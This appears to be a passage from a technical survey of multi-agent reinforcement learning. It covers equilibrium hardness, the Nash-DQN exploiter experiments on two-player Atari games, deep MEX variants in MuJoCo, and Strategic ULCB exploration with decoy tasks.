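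The learner can avoid the hard problem by using more data. It can enclose the ellipsoid in a larger set with only $2d$ corners and find the best action for each corner, again by matching signs. With $d=100$, the learner solves 200 easy problems instead of comparing $2^{100}$ actions. But the larger set can be wider by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 10 here. The regret bound grows by the same factor, so the same guarantee requires 100 times as many episodes.

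### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game in polynomial time, but finding one in a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no polynomial-time method is known. An algorithm that must find a Nash equilibrium of its estimated general-sum game, as MAMEX may, therefore has a hard problem to solve even after it has learned the rules perfectly.

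A CCE of a matrix game is a solution to a linear program with one variable per joint action. This is manageable for two players, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of players. In an $H$-step game, the players can solve these programs backwards from the last step.

Equilibria are harder to compute in games that never end. D'Andrea and Light cite a 2023 result by Daskalakis and colleagues that, in discounted games, where later rewards count for less, it is PPAD-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) whose policy is the same at every time. This holds even for approximate CCEs in games where two players take turns. When only one player acts in each state, such a CCE is also a Nash equilibrium, because there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a CCE whose policy changes over time. In 2026,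 Farina and colleagues extended the hardness result to games in which a single player controls the transitions.

Regularisation makes some equilibria easier to compute. Yang and colleagues point out that common first-order methods for zero-sum matrix games converge at a linear rate when a KL penalty is added, so each iteration removes a fixed fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, about 130 iterations reduce the error by a factor of a million.

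### Nash-DQN and its exploiter

Few experiments directly test optimism in deep multi-agent learning. In the main deep-learning test of an exploiter, exploration is random, and the deep-learning tests of MEX have no opponent. Among the newer methods, the 2025 paper on VMG is purely theoretical, and RQRE-OVI was tested on coordination games in 2026 but relies on linear features.

The exploiter test comes from Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*. They start from DQN, a standard single-agent method that trains a neural network on stored transitions to predict Q-values. Their two-player version, Nash-DQN, predicts a payoff for every pair of actions, and the players follow an equilibrium of the resulting matrix game. The training target uses the value of the matrix game at the next state.

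Nash-DQN-Exploiter adds a second network that estimates the main policy's value against its best response. The min-player chooses its actions using this single fitted estimate, whereas the exploiter in GOLF with Exploiter uses the lowest value estimate consistent with the data.

Both versions explore by $\epsilon$-greedy randomisation, in which both players choose random actions with probability $\epsilon$, so the experiments test the exploiter but not optimistic exploration. In the video games, $\epsilon$ falls so slowly that about a third of all training steps are random if episodes run their full length.

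Ding and colleagues trained each method for 50,000 episodes on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, with each game cut to 300 steps. They then froze each learned policy and trained a new DQN opponent against it for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the highest smoothed reward this opponent reached, so lower is better. The baselines are self-play and three methods that train against collections of past policies.

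| Game | Best baseline | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 2.87 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN beats every baseline in five of the six games, which supports solving a matrix game at each state. Adding the exploiter does not help, since Nash-DQN-Exploiter is easier to exploit than plain Nash-DQN in five games and also does worse than the best baseline in Boxing. These figures come from one of two sets of results, one for the best models and one for averages, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. The other set also favours plain Nash-DQN in five games.

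The test underestimates exploitability. These games are symmetric, so a true best response earns at least 0. A reward of −74.57 means the test opponent failed to find one. Ding and colleagues trained opponents for 50,000 episodes against some of the strongest policies, and these policies remained hard to exploit except in Double Dunk.

The Boxing games show that a policy trained by plain self-play can lose to replies it was never tested against. Self-play sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner, which works against opponents that never learn to reach it. The new DQN opponent reached the corner and won by a wide margin.

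The results were mixed on two small random Markov games, where the exact equilibrium is available for comparison. In the smaller game, the test opponent earned 0.32 against the exploiter version and 0.39 against plain Nash-DQN. In the larger game, it earned 0.20 and 0.15, respectively. Rewards varied by more than 1 between episodes, so 1,000 test episodes are too few to clearly distinguish either difference from noise. Against the exact equilibrium in the smaller game, the opponent earned 0.27, slightly less than the 0.30 that a best response earns.

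Solving matrix games takes much of the computing time. Ding and colleagues chose a solver that takes 0.0015 seconds for a 6×6 game on a laptop, while one that lists all equilibria takes 0.75 seconds. Each training update solves one game for each of 128 transitions. With one update per step over 50,000 full episodes, solving the games one at a time with the faster solver would take about 33 days. Ding also describes this work in his 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*.

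### Reward-biased fitting in deep learning

*Maximize to Explore* tests deep versions of MEX on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the harder tasks, a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a target speed or position, so random movement rarely produces a reward to learn from. The results are averages over five random seeds.

The model-based version gives the cleaner comparison because it adds only one term to an existing method, MBPO, which learns a model of the robot's movements and trains a policy inside it. The new term adjusts the model to raise the value of the current policy, while the likelihood term keeps the model close to the data. The modified method outperformed MBPO on the sparse-reward tasks.

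The model-free version of MEX builds on TD3, another standard method. TD3 failed on many of the sparse-reward tasks, where this version did much better. It also learned faster and reached higher rewards than TD3 on the ordinary tasks.

This second version departs further from the theory. Raising the current policy's value directly could make training unstable, so the objective subtracts the average value of random actions. The bias therefore favours a large gap in value between the policy's actions and random ones, instead of a high value at the initial state. The objective also uses the ordinary squared error without subtracting the error of the best fit.

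These experiments are evidence that a value bias can help a neural network explore. This bias is the part of MEX-MG that carries over directly from the single-learner setting. The experiments do not test whether two biased fits can find an equilibrium, or whether training remains stable when the exploiter must respond to a changing policy.

### Exploring states that no sensible opponent allows

Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that optimism can also waste effort in competitive games. If both players are optimistic about an unknown state, they cooperate to reach it because each expects to gain there. In a zero-sum game they cannot both be right, and rational opponents may never let play reach that state.

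The one-step game below shows the problem. Each cell gives the max-player's payoff. The players have not yet both cooperated in the same round, so the payoff for that outcome, $x$, is unknown but lies between −1 and 1.

| | Min-player cooperates | Min-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Max-player cooperates** | $x$ | −0.5 |
| **Max-player defects** | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever $x$ is, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The max-player would abandon joint cooperation if $x$ is below 0.5, and the min-player would if $x$ is above −0.5. But VI-ULCB gives the max-player an upper estimate of 1 for joint cooperation and the min-player a lower estimate of −1. Joint cooperation is then an equilibrium under these estimates, so the players may try it even though the result cannot affect the solution.

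Loftin and colleagues propose Strategic ULCB, in which each player explores only with policies it could plausibly use against a strong opponent. At every state the algorithm solves two zero-sum games, one on the upper estimates $\overline Q$ and one on the lower estimates $\underline Q$. The max-player explores with its equilibrium policy $\mu$ from the upper game, and the min-player explores with its equilibrium policy $\nu$ from the lower game. The algorithm returns the other two policies, $\tilde\mu$ from the lower game and $\tilde\nu$ from the upper game. With this algorithm, both players explore by defecting in the cooperation game.

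In an earlier example, the players used $\mu$ against $\nu$ and kept playing (top, left). Strategic ULCB also keeps playing (top, left), but it does not return left as the min-player's policy. The upper estimate of (bottom, left) is still 1, so $\tilde\nu$ plays left at most half the time. This limits the payoff from bottom to 0.5, so the players can safely leave (bottom, left) untested.

The regret proof uses the fact that $\tilde\nu$ is a best reply to $\mu$ in the upper game, and $\tilde\mu$ is a best reply to $\nu$ in the lower game:

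$$\overline V=\mathbb E_{\mu\times\tilde\nu}[\overline Q]\le\mathbb E_{\mu\times\nu}[\overline Q],\qquad \underline V=\mathbb E_{\tilde\mu\times\nu}[\underline Q]\ge\mathbb E_{\mu\times\nu}[\underline Q].$$

The gap $\overline V-\underline V$ bounds the exploitability of the returned policies, and these inequalities bound the gap by bonuses along the path that $\mu$ and $\nu$ follow. The combined regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$, the same as for VI-ULCB. Strategic ULCB is also easier to compute because it solves only zero-sum matrix games.

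To measure how many samples optimistic exploration wastes, Loftin and colleagues built a game in which the max-player chooses one of several tasks. In all but one task, the min-player can immediately end the game in a tie, so solving these decoys is useless. Each task is a 20×20 grid that requires 19 correct moves in a row, which random play achieves about once in 524,000 attempts. With 10, 30 and 50 decoys, the number of samples the optimistic algorithms needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. The strategic versions were almost unaffected, and learned faster with 50 decoys than the optimistic versions did with 10. For a fair comparison, the optimistic algorithms also returned separate, cautious policies.

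The strategic versions also learned faster in random games where players take turns for five or six moves, with five or six choices each. These games contain no deliberate decoys, so the advantage is not limited to games designed to show it.

However, all these games are small and have deterministic transitions, so the model-based algorithms could set their bonuses to zero. The proof that Strategic ULCB explores only with plausible equilibrium policies also requires deterministic transitions. Loftin and colleagues leave function approximation to future work.

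The criticism applies to optimism shared by both players, but much less to self-play with an exploiter. Once the data show that ending a decoy task gives a tie, no surviving candidate can assign that task a game value above a tie. The max-player in GOLF with Exploiter then prefers the remaining task as long as it might be worth more than a tie.

Exploring states that a sensible opponent would block can also help with other goals. A careless opponent may later let the learner into a decoy task, where it can win only if it has learned how. VI-Zero explores widely for a similar reason, since it has to prepare for reward functions it has not yet seen.
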